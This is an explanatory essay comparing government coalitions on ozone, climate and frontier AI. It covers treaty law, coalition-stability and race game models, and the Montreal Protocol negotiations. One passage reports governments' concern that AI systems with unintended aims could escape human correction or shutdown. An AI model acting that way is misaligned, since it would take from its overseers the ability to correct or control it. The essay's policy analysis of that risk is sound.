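# Coalitions of Governments on Climate and AI Risk and the Record of Earlier Agreements

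## What coalitions of governments are and why shared risks need them

A coalition of governments is a group of states that act together on a shared aim, with or without a binding treaty. States have long formed coalitions for defence and trade, but coalitions against a risk to the whole planet are more recent. Governments built the first large one in the 1980s to protect the ozone layer and began to act together on climate change in the 1990s. Since 2023 they have issued a series of joint statements on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

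The results so far vary widely. Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol, the main ozone treaty. According to the International Science Council's *Happy birthday to the Montreal Protocol*, they have phased out 99% of the substances it controls. Nearly every country has also joined the climate treaties at some point, yet the level of carbon dioxide in the air reached another record high in 2025. Governments' agreements on AI have mostly been declarations, which usually create no legal duties.

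### Why separate states restrain themselves too little

A refrigerator that leaks in Lyon adds to the ozone loss over Antarctica, and an AI model trained in one country can do damage in any other. A state that restrains its own industry therefore protects everyone, including states that did nothing, but bears the cost of that restraint itself. Economists call this kind of protection a public good because people benefit whether or not they paid for it, and one person's benefit leaves no less for others.

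Some invented numbers show how strong the pull is. Suppose fifty equal states each suffer 2% of the damage from some pollutant, and each can spend $1 billion on cuts that would prevent $10 billion of damage worldwide. For the world as a whole the cuts are a bargain. But a state that cuts alone gets back only 2% of that $10 billion, or $200 million, and ends up $800 million worse off. If all fifty cut, each gains $10 billion and pays $1 billion, a net gain of $9 billion. Even then, any one of them would do better to drop out, because the other forty-nine would still save it $9.8 billion and it would pay nothing. Enjoying the benefit of others' restraint without bearing its cost is free riding. It takes no ill will, only a government that counts costs and benefits to its own citizens. (Formal models of cooperation refine this picture, and some of them are less gloomy.)

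A national government deals with free riders by passing a law or a tax. No world government exists to do the same to states. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions, but China and the United States, which emit the most carbon dioxide and are home to the leading AI developers, can each veto them. Cooperation therefore depends on consent, which any state can withhold.

Restraining an industry can also look worse to a government than it would from the arithmetic alone, because the industry may grow somewhere else instead. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. A government with this worry may hesitate to restrain the industry even if it takes the danger seriously.

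Governments can still act alone. The United States banned CFCs, the main ozone-destroying gases, from most spray cans in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol. Sometimes restraint also serves a state's own interests. States buy solar panels for cheap electricity as well as for the climate. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a 0.4% fall in fossil emissions for the year and attributes it to growth in solar and wind power and to the energy shock of the Iran conflict. But it also finds that clean energy is not yet growing fast enough for a durable decline, so self-interest has helped but has not been enough.

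Some governments have drawn the same conclusion about acting alone on AI. On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which says that no state, company or international organisation "can solely manage all these risks".

### Three shared risks

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that manufacturers once put in almost all refrigerators and air conditioners, and in spray cans and foams. They suited these uses partly because they react with so little, but UNEP's *20 Questions and Answers* explains that this stability also makes them dangerous. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they accumulate until air currents carry them into the stratosphere, the layer that begins 10 to 15 kilometres up and holds about 90% of the world's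 ozone. There, ultraviolet light from the Sun splits them and sets off reactions that release chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂). The resulting ClO then reacts with a loose oxygen atom, which frees the chlorine (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). One chlorine atom can repeat this thousands of times before it binds with some other gas. Over Antarctica, reactions on very cold clouds convert much more of the chlorine into its destructive form, and at the end of winter the loss can reach 2 to 3% of the ozone a day, creating the "ozone hole". Thinner ozone lets more ultraviolet-B radiation reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts, weakens immune systems and harms crops.

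The ozone layer recovers slowly because some of these gases last about a century. In 2020 the air held only 2.8% less CFC-12, one of the principal CFCs, than in 1993. UNEP expects substantial recovery by the middle of this century. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports newer research in which space debris and leaks of ozone-depleting chemicals used as raw materials delay that recovery by up to a decade. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) ranks the Antarctic hole of 2025 as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. Weather can contribute to one mild year, so the long trend is better evidence than any single ranking.

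Greenhouse gases, chiefly carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas, trap heat that the Earth would otherwise radiate into space. Warming depends much more on the total amount in the air than on any one year's emissions. In 2025 the concentration of carbon dioxide was 53% above its 1750 level, and methane was 167% above, according to the WMO figures in Xinhua's *Greenhouse gas levels reach record high in 2025* (2026). Enerdata's *WMO reports record greenhouse gas concentrations in 2025* (2026) gives the carbon dioxide level as 426.8 parts per million, up 2.8 in a year. One part per million weighs about 7.8 billion tonnes, so the air gained roughly 22 billion tonnes. The Global Carbon Project puts total human emissions for 2026 at 43.3 billion tonnes, so about half of a year's emissions stay in the air while oceans and plants absorb the rest. The concentration would therefore keep rising even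 if emissions fell by a tenth. Carbon dioxide also affects the climate for decades and even centuries, so much of the benefit of a cut goes to people not yet born, which gives today's governments another reason to leave the cuts to others.

The third risk comes from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The signatories of the Paris Declaration named two sources of danger. The first is that people could misuse a model to break into computer networks or to get expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In biology, the fear is that a model could supply the know-how that would-be attackers lack. The second is that developers may train a system whose aims differ from what they intended. As such systems act more independently, people could lose the ability to correct them or shut them down, which governments call loss of control. The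 signatories also acknowledged the risk that users remove the safeguards from "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. A state that regulates only its own developers does not control the models that its residents download from abroad.

Scientists can measure ozone and carbon dioxide in agreed units, but no comparable quantity exists for AI danger, and the declaration doesn't estimate how likely any of these harms is. When a government names a risk, this shows little more than that it takes the risk seriously enough to sign something. Still, governments also signed the ozone treaty before the science was certain. The International Science Council recalls that research aircraft were still measuring ozone-depleting compounds over Antarctica at the time.

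### When a promise is binding

Whether a promise between governments is legally binding depends on what they intended. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* describes a treaty as a written agreement under international law by which states or international organisations intend to create legal rights and duties. A document's title is weak evidence of that intent, since states have called their treaties conventions, protocols, charters and agreements. States usually call a document a "declaration" when they do not want to bind themselves, as with the Rio Declaration of 1992 on environment and development, but Britain and China did bind themselves by their Joint Declaration of 1984 on Hong Kong.

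A government normally joins a treaty in two steps, first signing it and later ratifying it. For most large treaties, signing does not commit the government to the terms, although it must not act in the meantime to defeat the treaty's purpose. By ratifying, the state formally consents to the obligations. The interval gives the government time to win over its parliament and pass the laws that the treaty requires, but governments have often signed treaties without going on to ratify them. A state that never signed can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. The Council of Europe defines a party as a state that has consented in either way and for which the treaty is in force.

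A treaty enters into force when it becomes binding. Treaties among many states commonly require a set number of ratifications first, and some also require ratification by a particular category of state. This can take years. The Kigali Amendment extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, coolants that do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate. Governments adopted it in 2016, and it entered into force in 2019, according to NOAA's timeline.

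Environmental diplomats often split an agreement between two treaties. A framework convention sets aims and procedures, and a later protocol sets specific duties, which each state accepts or declines separately. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments agreed to cooperate on observing the ozone layer, on research and on exchanging information. The Montreal Protocol set limits on CFCs two years later. This split lets governments that cannot yet agree on cuts agree to keep measuring the problem and meeting. It also lets a state join the convention without the protocol, as the United States did when it ratified the climate convention of 1992 but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol that followed.

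### Four kinds of coalition

A near-universal treaty is open to all states and has nearly all of them as parties. The Montreal Protocol is the clearest case, since every state had ratified it by 2009. When every state is a party, none can free ride by staying out, though a party can still break its commitments. Treaties this broad usually have terms weak enough for every state to accept, but the Montreal Protocol largely avoided this problem.

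A club gives its members benefits that it denies to outsiders, or penalises outsiders. One example is the European Union's carbon border charge, which since January 2026 has applied to imports of steel, cement and several other goods, based on the carbon emitted in making them. Goods from Norway and Switzerland are exempt because Norway takes part in the EU's carbon market and Switzerland has linked its own market to it. A coalition can also change from one kind into another. The Montreal Protocol, which eventually gained universal membership, grew partly by working as a club. It at first concentrated on the industrialised countries that used the most CFCs, and its parties restricted trade with countries that had not ratified it. The International Science Council credits those restrictions with drawing in more states and avoiding the free-rider problem.

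Members of a negotiating bloc agree on a position and argue for it together inside a larger negotiation. Island and low-lying coastal countries formed the Alliance of Small Island States in 1990 and have bargained jointly in the UN climate talks ever since. Its 39 members emit very little, so cutting their own emissions would make little difference. They try instead to persuade large emitters to act, and the results of this kind of bloc are found in what other states promise.

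A joint declaration is the quickest kind of agreement to make, because it needs no ratification. The Paris Declaration of November 2026 was signed by Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and by companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Neither the United States nor China signed. (The Élysée, the French presidency, published the same text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), so both names are in use.) A declaration can include companies, which have no power to conclude treaties. But a signatory that ignores a declaration faces no legal penalty under it, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported a complaint from the French AI safety group CeSIA that this one lacks enforcement power.

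The agreements that matter most for ozone, climate and AI are these:

- 1985: Vienna Convention, the framework treaty on the ozone layer
- 1987: Montreal Protocol, with limits on CFCs and other ozone-depleting substances
- 1992: United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change
- 1997: Kyoto Protocol, with binding emission limits for developed countries
- 2015: Paris Agreement, under which each party sets its own climate target
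- 2023: Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted
- 2026: Paris Declaration on AI safety and security

The ozone and climate treaties both began with a framework convention, followed a few years later by a protocol. The chlorine entering the stratosphere peaked in 1993, six years after the Montreal Protocol, but carbon dioxide has not peaked almost three decades after Kyoto. Legal form alone cannot explain this difference, so other factors must affect whether such coalitions form, last and change what their members do. One likely factor is the nature of the problem. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, while nearly every economy burns fossil fuel. Frontier AI is closer to CFCs in this respect because it has only a handful of leading developers, but governments also have to fear that a rival's AI will give it a military advantage, which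 was not a concern with CFCs.

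## Working out what kind of cooperation problem the states face

In the example of fifty polluting states, each state did better by dropping out, assuming the others carried on as before, and this made the prospects for any coalition look poor. In practice, the others might respond by doing less, and a state that expects this has a reason to stay.

Barrett (1994), an economist, built this response into a model in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* to look for agreements that would hold with nobody to enforce them. In a self-enforcing agreement, no member gains by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider gains by joining (external stability).

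### How large a coalition can hold itself together

In a simple example with ten identical states, cutting emissions costs a state 4 and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1.5. A state acting alone would pay 4 to gain 1.5, so it makes no cut. Members of a coalition choose what is best for the members as a group. In a coalition of two, each cut would bring the members only 3 in total, so they make no cuts either. In a coalition of three, each cut brings the members 4.5, so all three cut their emissions.

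| Members | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 33 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 44 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 55 |
| 10 | 11 | – | 110 |

Three is the only size at which a coalition both cuts emissions and lasts. A member that left would gain zero instead of 0.5, because the other two would stop cutting, so the coalition is internally stable. It is also externally stable, because an outsider gets 4.5 without cutting and would get only 2 as a fourth member. Larger coalitions lose members. A member of a group of four gets 2, but it would get 4.5 if it left, because the other three would keep cutting. The ten states therefore gain 33 in total, out of a possible 110.

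If the cost of a cut rises from 4 to 14, a cut is worth making only when the coalition has all ten members (a benefit of 15 against a cost of 14). All the cutting would stop if any one of them left, so everyone stays, but each state gains only 1 and the world gains 10. The large coalition holds together here because the benefit of cutting exceeds the cost by so little that every member is needed.

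In Barrett's model, states choose how much to cut as well as whether to. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) published a version in which a state's net benefit is wQ − cq²/2, where q is its own cut, Q is the sum of all cuts, w is the benefit to each state of one unit, and c sets how steeply costs rise. A state acting alone cuts until the cost of the next unit equals its own benefit from it, which gives q = w/c. Each member of a coalition of k states counts the benefit to all k, so it cuts k times as much. If a member leaves, it and the remaining members all cut less. The leaver loses 2(k − 1)w²/c in benefits and saves (k² − 1)w²/2c in costs. The savings exceed the losses when the coalition has more than three members, so a member of a larger coalition does better by leaving.

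With ten states and the FAO's values for w and c, the coalition of three raises the world's net benefit from 38,000 to 57,200. Full cooperation would raise it to 200,000, so the coalition achieves about 12% of the possible improvement. With other cost and benefit curves, stable coalitions ranged from no states to all of them. But when many states shared the problem, a large proportion of them joined only if full cooperation would have added very little.

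Barrett also tried a second model, in which the same states face the same choice repeatedly. They can then punish a state that cheats by making smaller cuts in future, but only if they would not prefer to forgive it and renegotiate. He concluded from both models that agreements can do little when many countries share the resource.

The Montreal Protocol, with its universal membership and deep cuts, is an obvious exception. The model leaves out much that could explain this. Its states are identical, whereas real states differ, and the FAO points out that those with the most to gain are the natural founders. The model's states also interact only over pollution, so they cannot penalise an outsider in some other way. Being able to do so would change the sums in the table.

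### Prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts

The ten-state example is a prisoner's dilemma when each state decides on its own. Each state does best by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, even though all of them would be better off if they all cooperated. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells, each of whom gains by betraying the other.

In the stag hunt, also known as a coordination game or trust dilemma, two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each does best to wait for the stag if the other is expected to wait, and to chase a hare if the other is expected to chase one. Once both are waiting for the stag or both are chasing hares, neither would switch alone, but both prefer the outcome with the stag.

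The two games require different treaties. In a stag hunt, a government that wants to restrain itself mainly needs assurance that others will too. In a prisoner's dilemma, assurance is useless or even harmful, because a state that is sure of the others' restraint can safely take advantage of it. The treaty has to change the payoffs instead.

A catastrophe with a known trigger point can turn the first game into the second. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, who played in groups of ten for real money. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for emission cuts. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group, whoever bought it. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost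 €15. Before buying, players proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

The game is a stag hunt, because each player does best to contribute only if the others do. If the other nine players buy 15 chips each, the tenth should spend €6 on 15 chips to avoid losing €15. If the other nine buy nothing, the tenth cannot reach 150 chips alone and should keep the money.

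Groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss in 18 of 20 games. Each of the two failures was caused by a single player who bought far fewer chips than pledged. Half of these groups knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten succeeded, so uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. But when the threshold itself was uncertain, and could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, 16 of 20 groups bought so few that the loss was certain. The other four had at least an 80% chance of losing, and all four lost. Players in these games proposed on average that their group buy about 166 chips, but the groups bought fewer than half that number.

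The incentives explain this collapse. Once a group has 100 chips, each additional chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. A chip costs €1 but is worth only 20 cents to the player who buys it, 15 cents from the lower risk and the usual 5 cents. It is worth €2 to the ten players together, so they are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

By the same arithmetic, if the threshold could lie anywhere in a range R chips wide, one more chip reduces its buyer's expected loss by €15/R, at a net cost of 95 cents. Buying it therefore pays only if R is below about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction with 500 students and five ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*.

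| Threshold | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The remaining six groups in the 145-to-155 game still had at least a 30% chance of escaping, so behaviour did change sharply about where the theory said it would. (The results for the top and bottom rows are the same as in 2012, so Barrett and Dannenberg probably reused those sessions. The middle three are new.)

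Better science might help states cooperate if it narrows the range early enough. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a similar game, played over ten rounds by 240 people in Australia in groups of six. Halfway through, some groups received a rough or precise warning that narrowed the range. Nine of the ten groups that knew the threshold from the start contributed at least $120, the middle of every range. So did seven of the ten that received a precise warning, four of the ten that received a rough one, and three of the ten that started with a range and received no warning. With so few groups, the difference between seven and three could be due to chance.

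Students playing for a few euros differ greatly from governments, but the pattern resembles the climate talks, where governments agreed in 2009 to keep warming below 2°C and then pledged cuts too small to do it. More encouragingly, the formula also predicts that the tolerable range grows with the size of the loss, though these experiments did not test this. If each player had stood to lose €150, the limit would have been about 158 chips, wide enough for even the most uncertain threshold in the table. If a catastrophe is bad enough compared with the cost of avoiding it, states may be able to coordinate without knowing exactly where the threshold lies.

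### Whether a race to superintelligence is a problem of trust

That possibility matters for AI because nobody knows how capable a system must be before people can no longer control it. Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most or all cognitive tasks as well as people, and superintelligence, which would do them far better.

People who want their country to race to build AGI usually describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the payoffs this view implies. A state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do, and 0 for holding back alone, though only the order of these numbers matters. They traced the view to four assumptions, which are that AGI is feasible soon, that it would let its owner dominate every rival, that a nation's security depends on who gets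 it, and that others are already racing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accepted that superintelligence could give a state a decisive military advantage, but argued that this was a reason not to race. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, and a developer that lost control of the system would face the same overwhelming force. They concluded that states face a trust dilemma, in which a state that understood these dangers would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected others to.

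A small example helps show what divides the two sides. Two states can each race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 40. If one or both race, there is a catastrophe with probability q, and each state loses 200. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. A state that races alone is then sure to win, and if both race, each has an even chance.

| What the state does | Expected payoff | If q = 0.1 | If q = 0.3 |
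|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back, as does its rival | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Races alone | 100 − 300q | 70 | 10 |
| Races, as does its rival | 50 − 250q | 25 | −25 |
| Holds back while its rival races | −200q | −20 | −60 |

A state that expects its rival to race should race as well, because 50 − 250q is more than −200q for any q below 1. If it expects the rival to hold back, it should race only if q is below 0.2, where racing alone is better than the 40 it would get from mutual restraint. Both states do worse in a race than under mutual restraint once q is above 0.04. They are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma when q is between 0.04 and 0.2, and in a stag hunt when it is above 0.2. When q is below 0.04, both states do better if they both race than if they both hold back, so they would gain nothing from an agreement.

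No government knows q, so each will act on its own estimate. Suppose one puts it at 0.3 and the other at 0.1. The second will race whatever the first does, so the first will race too, even though it thinks the race is a very bad idea. Two worried governments also need some trust in each other, though they need less the more dangerous they both believe the race to be. If both put q at 0.25, each should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 71% likely to do so. If both put it at 0.5, 22% is enough.

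The same two possibilities appear in published models. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled two countries choosing between careful and accelerated development. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from one half to 1 − x. Being first is worth A, being second is worth B, and any acceleration brings a shared loss c. If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is smaller, they can settle on restraint. In a version with many rounds, restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Abraham and colleagues assumed throughout that both governments assess the risks and rewards identically, whereas a negotiator would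 have to bring about that shared assessment.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one state to be ahead and assumes that a racing winner has a 15% chance of losing control. If the two states are equally capable, there is little doubt about the technology and the winner takes the whole prize, the paper's formulas make a mutual pause stable once losing control is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Each state would pause even if the other raced only if that ratio were above about 8.9. If the loser still got 30% of the prize, the threshold for a stable mutual pause would fall to about 0.8. When one state leads, the paper also finds cases in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, which is a problem for any agreement between unequal powers.

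Small changes in the assumptions change the type of game. In the two-state example, where the loss is twice the prize, a 15% risk produces a prisoner's dilemma. With the same risk and ratio, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues produce a stag hunt, because a lone racer wins about 82% of the time instead of always and two states that pause do somewhat better than in the example. Analysts can use such models to identify the beliefs under which restraint would hold, but not to establish that governments have those beliefs.

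The evidence on that is mixed. Roussel and colleagues point to open letters, opinion polls and new government institutes as signs that people take the danger more seriously. But most of this evidence concerns researchers and the public, and a government can set up a safety institute while still trying to win. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote President Trump as saying in September 2026 that whoever wins AI wins. They also think China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American race would be based partly on a mistaken view of China, and in a stag hunt such a mistake is enough to start a race.

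The premise that AI would give one side a decisive advantage is also doubtful. Some of the analysts whom Rendall and colleagues discuss expect countermeasures to protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, or expect espionage to erase any lead. In the models, a smaller prize makes restraint easier, but it also weakens Katzke and Futerman's argument, because the danger of a preventive attack came from the size of the prize. The two sides could then be in an ordinary competition for a modest military and economic edge, in which neither sees enough danger to stop.

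In a stag hunt, states also need to be able to check on each other, or neither can be confident enough to cooperate. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Rendall and colleagues, however, describe AI as hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, and regard present methods of assessing its capabilities as imprecise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think a state can influence whether its opponent races.

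### How the incentives differ between ozone, climate and AI

| | Ozone in 1987 | Climate | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of restraint | Small beside the benefit | High in many industries, lower where clean power is cheap | Possibly very high, in lost growth and power |
| Key actors | A few chemical companies and the countries that used most CFCs | Nearly every economy | The United States, China and a handful of developers |
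| Substitutes | On the way | Good for electricity, weaker elsewhere | No equal to the most capable models |
| Agreement about the danger | Wide | Wide on warming, much less on thresholds | Low |
| Military value | Little | Little | High |

For the United States, cutting CFCs may not have been a prisoner's dilemma. In May 1987, four months before governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore 1987), a memorandum from President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated the benefits of the controls under negotiation. A freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 skin cancer deaths among Americans already alive or born by 2075. A further 30% cut would prevent another 78,700, which the memorandum valued at $106 billion. At the same value per life, the first step was worth about $1.3 trillion. Moore considered these benefits much larger than the cost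 of the controls, even without counting cataracts, non-fatal cancers or non-health damage. The estimate is biased upwards because it assumed that people would not change their behaviour to protect themselves, but the gap between benefits and costs was wide. Five days later, the Domestic Policy Council's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), a briefing for the president's cabinet-level advisers, described the costs of inaction as "potentially enormous".

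Sunstein (2008) argued in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that this balance of costs and benefits explains why the United States accepted the ozone treaty with relative ease and rejected the Kyoto Protocol. By his account, cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if it acted alone. In the ten-state example, this would be like one state gaining more than 4 from its own cut. That state would cut without any coalition, and its only problem would be that others might leave the cutting to it. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency raised this concern in December 1987. According to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, he said that if his agency imposed the limits independently, some other nations might decide they had no need to join.

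The environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw objected that Sunstein's comparison understates how different the two problems are, and that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable. The second objection has some merit for climate change, because much of the harm lies far in the future and a small change in how an economist weighs it can reverse the result. The objection is weaker for the American ozone decision, because the estimated benefit was so large that it would have exceeded the cost even after correcting for a big error.

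The choice in 1987 was also harder than it looks now. According to *Stratospheric Ozone*, a report by the US government's auditors at GAO, producers were still testing the leading alternative chemicals in November 1988, more than a year after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol. Governments could commit before the replacements were ready because they had good reason to expect some. They have no such expectation for frontier AI. Safer or narrower systems could deliver many of its benefits, but a state that wants the most capable model available cannot substitute a less capable one.

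It is hard to estimate how much states would lose by going without the most dangerous AI systems. Abraham and colleagues cite a forecast that AI could bring the world $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year, but that covers AI in general, and a limit on the most dangerous systems would sacrifice only part of it. Experts also disagree about the danger. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers that Roussel and colleagues cite, between 38% and 51% put the chance of a catastrophe such as permanent loss of human control at 10% or more, and the rest, about half or more, put it lower. In the two-state example, a 10% chance is well within the range that produces a prisoner's dilemma.

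AI's military value is the strongest reason to think the analogy with ozone fails. If one country had gone on making CFCs after the others stopped, it would have kept a modest industry and thinned everyone's ozone a little, and the others could have kept to the agreement without it. But a country that went on building frontier AI might gain power over those that had stopped, and fear of that could make them resume at once. The small number of leading developers, which makes AI resemble CFCs, also works against a coalition, because when only two or three powers matter, one refusal may be enough to undo the agreement.

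This objection applies more to some dangers from AI than to others. No government gains an edge over its rivals when a terrorist group uses a model to design a pathogen, so states can cooperate against that kind of misuse without giving up much. States would give up far more by limiting their own strongest models, and the ozone precedent is weakest for those limits.

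## Choosing the members and the rule for taking decisions

The founders of a coalition can begin with a few willing or powerful states and add others later, which is close to what the ozone negotiators did. They can instead invite every state at the start, as the climate negotiators did.

A small group can move faster, mainly because it has fewer members who might refuse. Suppose each state has a 1% chance of rejecting a given text, whatever the others do. The chance that every state accepts it is then 90% for a group of ten but only 14% for a group of 195. Real refusals are correlated, since oil exporters tend to object to the same sentences. Even so, a text meant for every state has to be acceptable to the most reluctant one, while a few willing states can promise each other more.

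A small coalition's promises cover less of the problem, however, which is why the stable coalition of three in the ten-state example achieved so little. States left out also have less reason to follow rules they had no say in, and they may include the states most exposed to the danger, which often did little to cause it. Starting small therefore makes most sense when a few states cause most of the problem, or when the founders have some way to bring in the rest.

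### The ozone negotiations of 1985 to 1987

Very few companies made CFCs. In 1983, 20 producers in Western Europe, the Americas, Australia and Japan sold about 645,000 tonnes of the two main types. *Some Observations on the Alternative Control Measures Proposed for Article 2* (1985), a European Commission paper for the other negotiators, assumed that these companies had about 90% of world capacity. Its figures also imply that factories in the European Community (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, made about 310,000 tonnes a year, nearly half of what the 20 companies sold. The EC was reluctant, but a treaty without it would have achieved little.

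The states that wanted stronger limits were the United States, Canada, the Nordic countries and Switzerland, known as the Toronto Group. In 1983 they proposed a worldwide ban on non-essential CFCs in spray cans, according to *ozone diplomacy* (2019), a history of the talks. By early 1985 they were offering each state a choice of four measures:

- cut CFC use in sprays by 80%
- ban it except for essential uses
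- cut it by 70% and cap production capacity
- cut CFC use of every kind by 20%

The EC proposed a 30% cut in sprays and a cap on production capacity.

Each side was asking the others to do what it had largely done already. The United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and the EC had a capacity limit. EC officials said the limit had caused no particular problem, which is unsurprising because European factories were running at about 65% of capacity and could have raised output by more than half before reaching it.

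The EC still had a good criticism of the American approach. CFC sales for sprays had halved between 1976 and 1983, but sales for other uses, such as refrigeration and foam, had grown by 4.5% a year. The European Commission calculated that if these uses grew by only 3% a year, total production would triple before 2030 even with sprays frozen at their 1983 level. It also pointed out that governments could monitor a few producers much more easily than thousands of users. The Toronto Group's spray bans would therefore have failed in the long run, though the EC's cap would have had no immediate effect.

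Governments signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, but it contained no limits. The EC was in no hurry afterwards either. In its *Annexes to COM(1985)644* (1985), the European Commission proposed to present a full re-examination of EC policy in the second half of 1986.

British scientists announced the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole that same spring. Researchers had expected slow thinning over many years, and neither the speed nor the size of the loss matched their forecasts. They argued for some time about whether industrial chlorine or a natural process was responsible. The idea of a "hole" alarmed the public in a way that a declining trend had not. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, their study of the chemical company DuPont, concluded that the hole broke the political stalemate before scientists had settled its cause.

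DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs, with more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In the 1970s it promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat, but it also lobbied against regulation. In the early 1980s it stopped funding its research on substitutes. In June 1986 two of its scientists began to recalculate the effect of growing production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Senior managers accepted their conclusion that output should not rise. That September an industry alliance that DuPont had helped to found came out in favour of international limits, and DuPont did the same later that month.

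DuPont also stood to make money from substitutes for CFCs. Losing the American spray market had left producers with too many factories, and the real price of CFCs had not risen for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, with fewer competitors able to make them. But customers would not pay that price while they could still buy CFCs, so the substitutes would have a market only if governments created one.

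American law gave the company another reason. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to act on its own finding that CFCs were dangerous. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* recounts that the settlement required the agency to decide on domestic production by 1986. If the United States regulated alone, only American companies would lose the right to use CFCs. American producers had already lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the spray ban, while their European rivals went on selling.

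Negotiators tried to ease the dispute before the formal talks. UNEP's record of a September 1986 workshop, which the American diplomat Richard Benedick chaired, lists trade associations for sprays, foams and frozen food among those present. When formal talks opened that December, the EC, led by Britain, France and Italy, still supported its industry's position. European producers suspected that DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough in substitutes, and they would accept limits only if these allowed some growth.

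In September 1987, governments compromised on halving CFC production and consumption by the late 1990s. This fell well short of the ten-year phase-out the EPA had wanted, but went much further than the EC's capacity cap. The treaty limited both production, as the EC had wanted, and consumption, which was closer to the Toronto Group's approach. It defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a government could calculate it from factory and customs records without inspecting every user.

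### Whether science, profit or American pressure decided it

Company executives later said they had simply followed the science, and diplomats credited a new environmental awareness. Maxwell and Briscoe gave most weight to DuPont's commercial interests, together with the alarm over the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation.

Profit alone can't explain why DuPont changed its position. Its scientists had identified possible substitutes for CFCs by the late 1970s, but the company spent the next several years fighting the rules that would have created a market for them. It changed its position only when domestic regulation looked likely. Its interests do explain why it then wanted a treaty instead of an American law.

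Science does not explain everything either, because European and American officials had read much the same research for a decade and drawn different conclusions. Even in 1987, DuPont representatives told Congress that ozone depletion was not an imminent crisis, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*.

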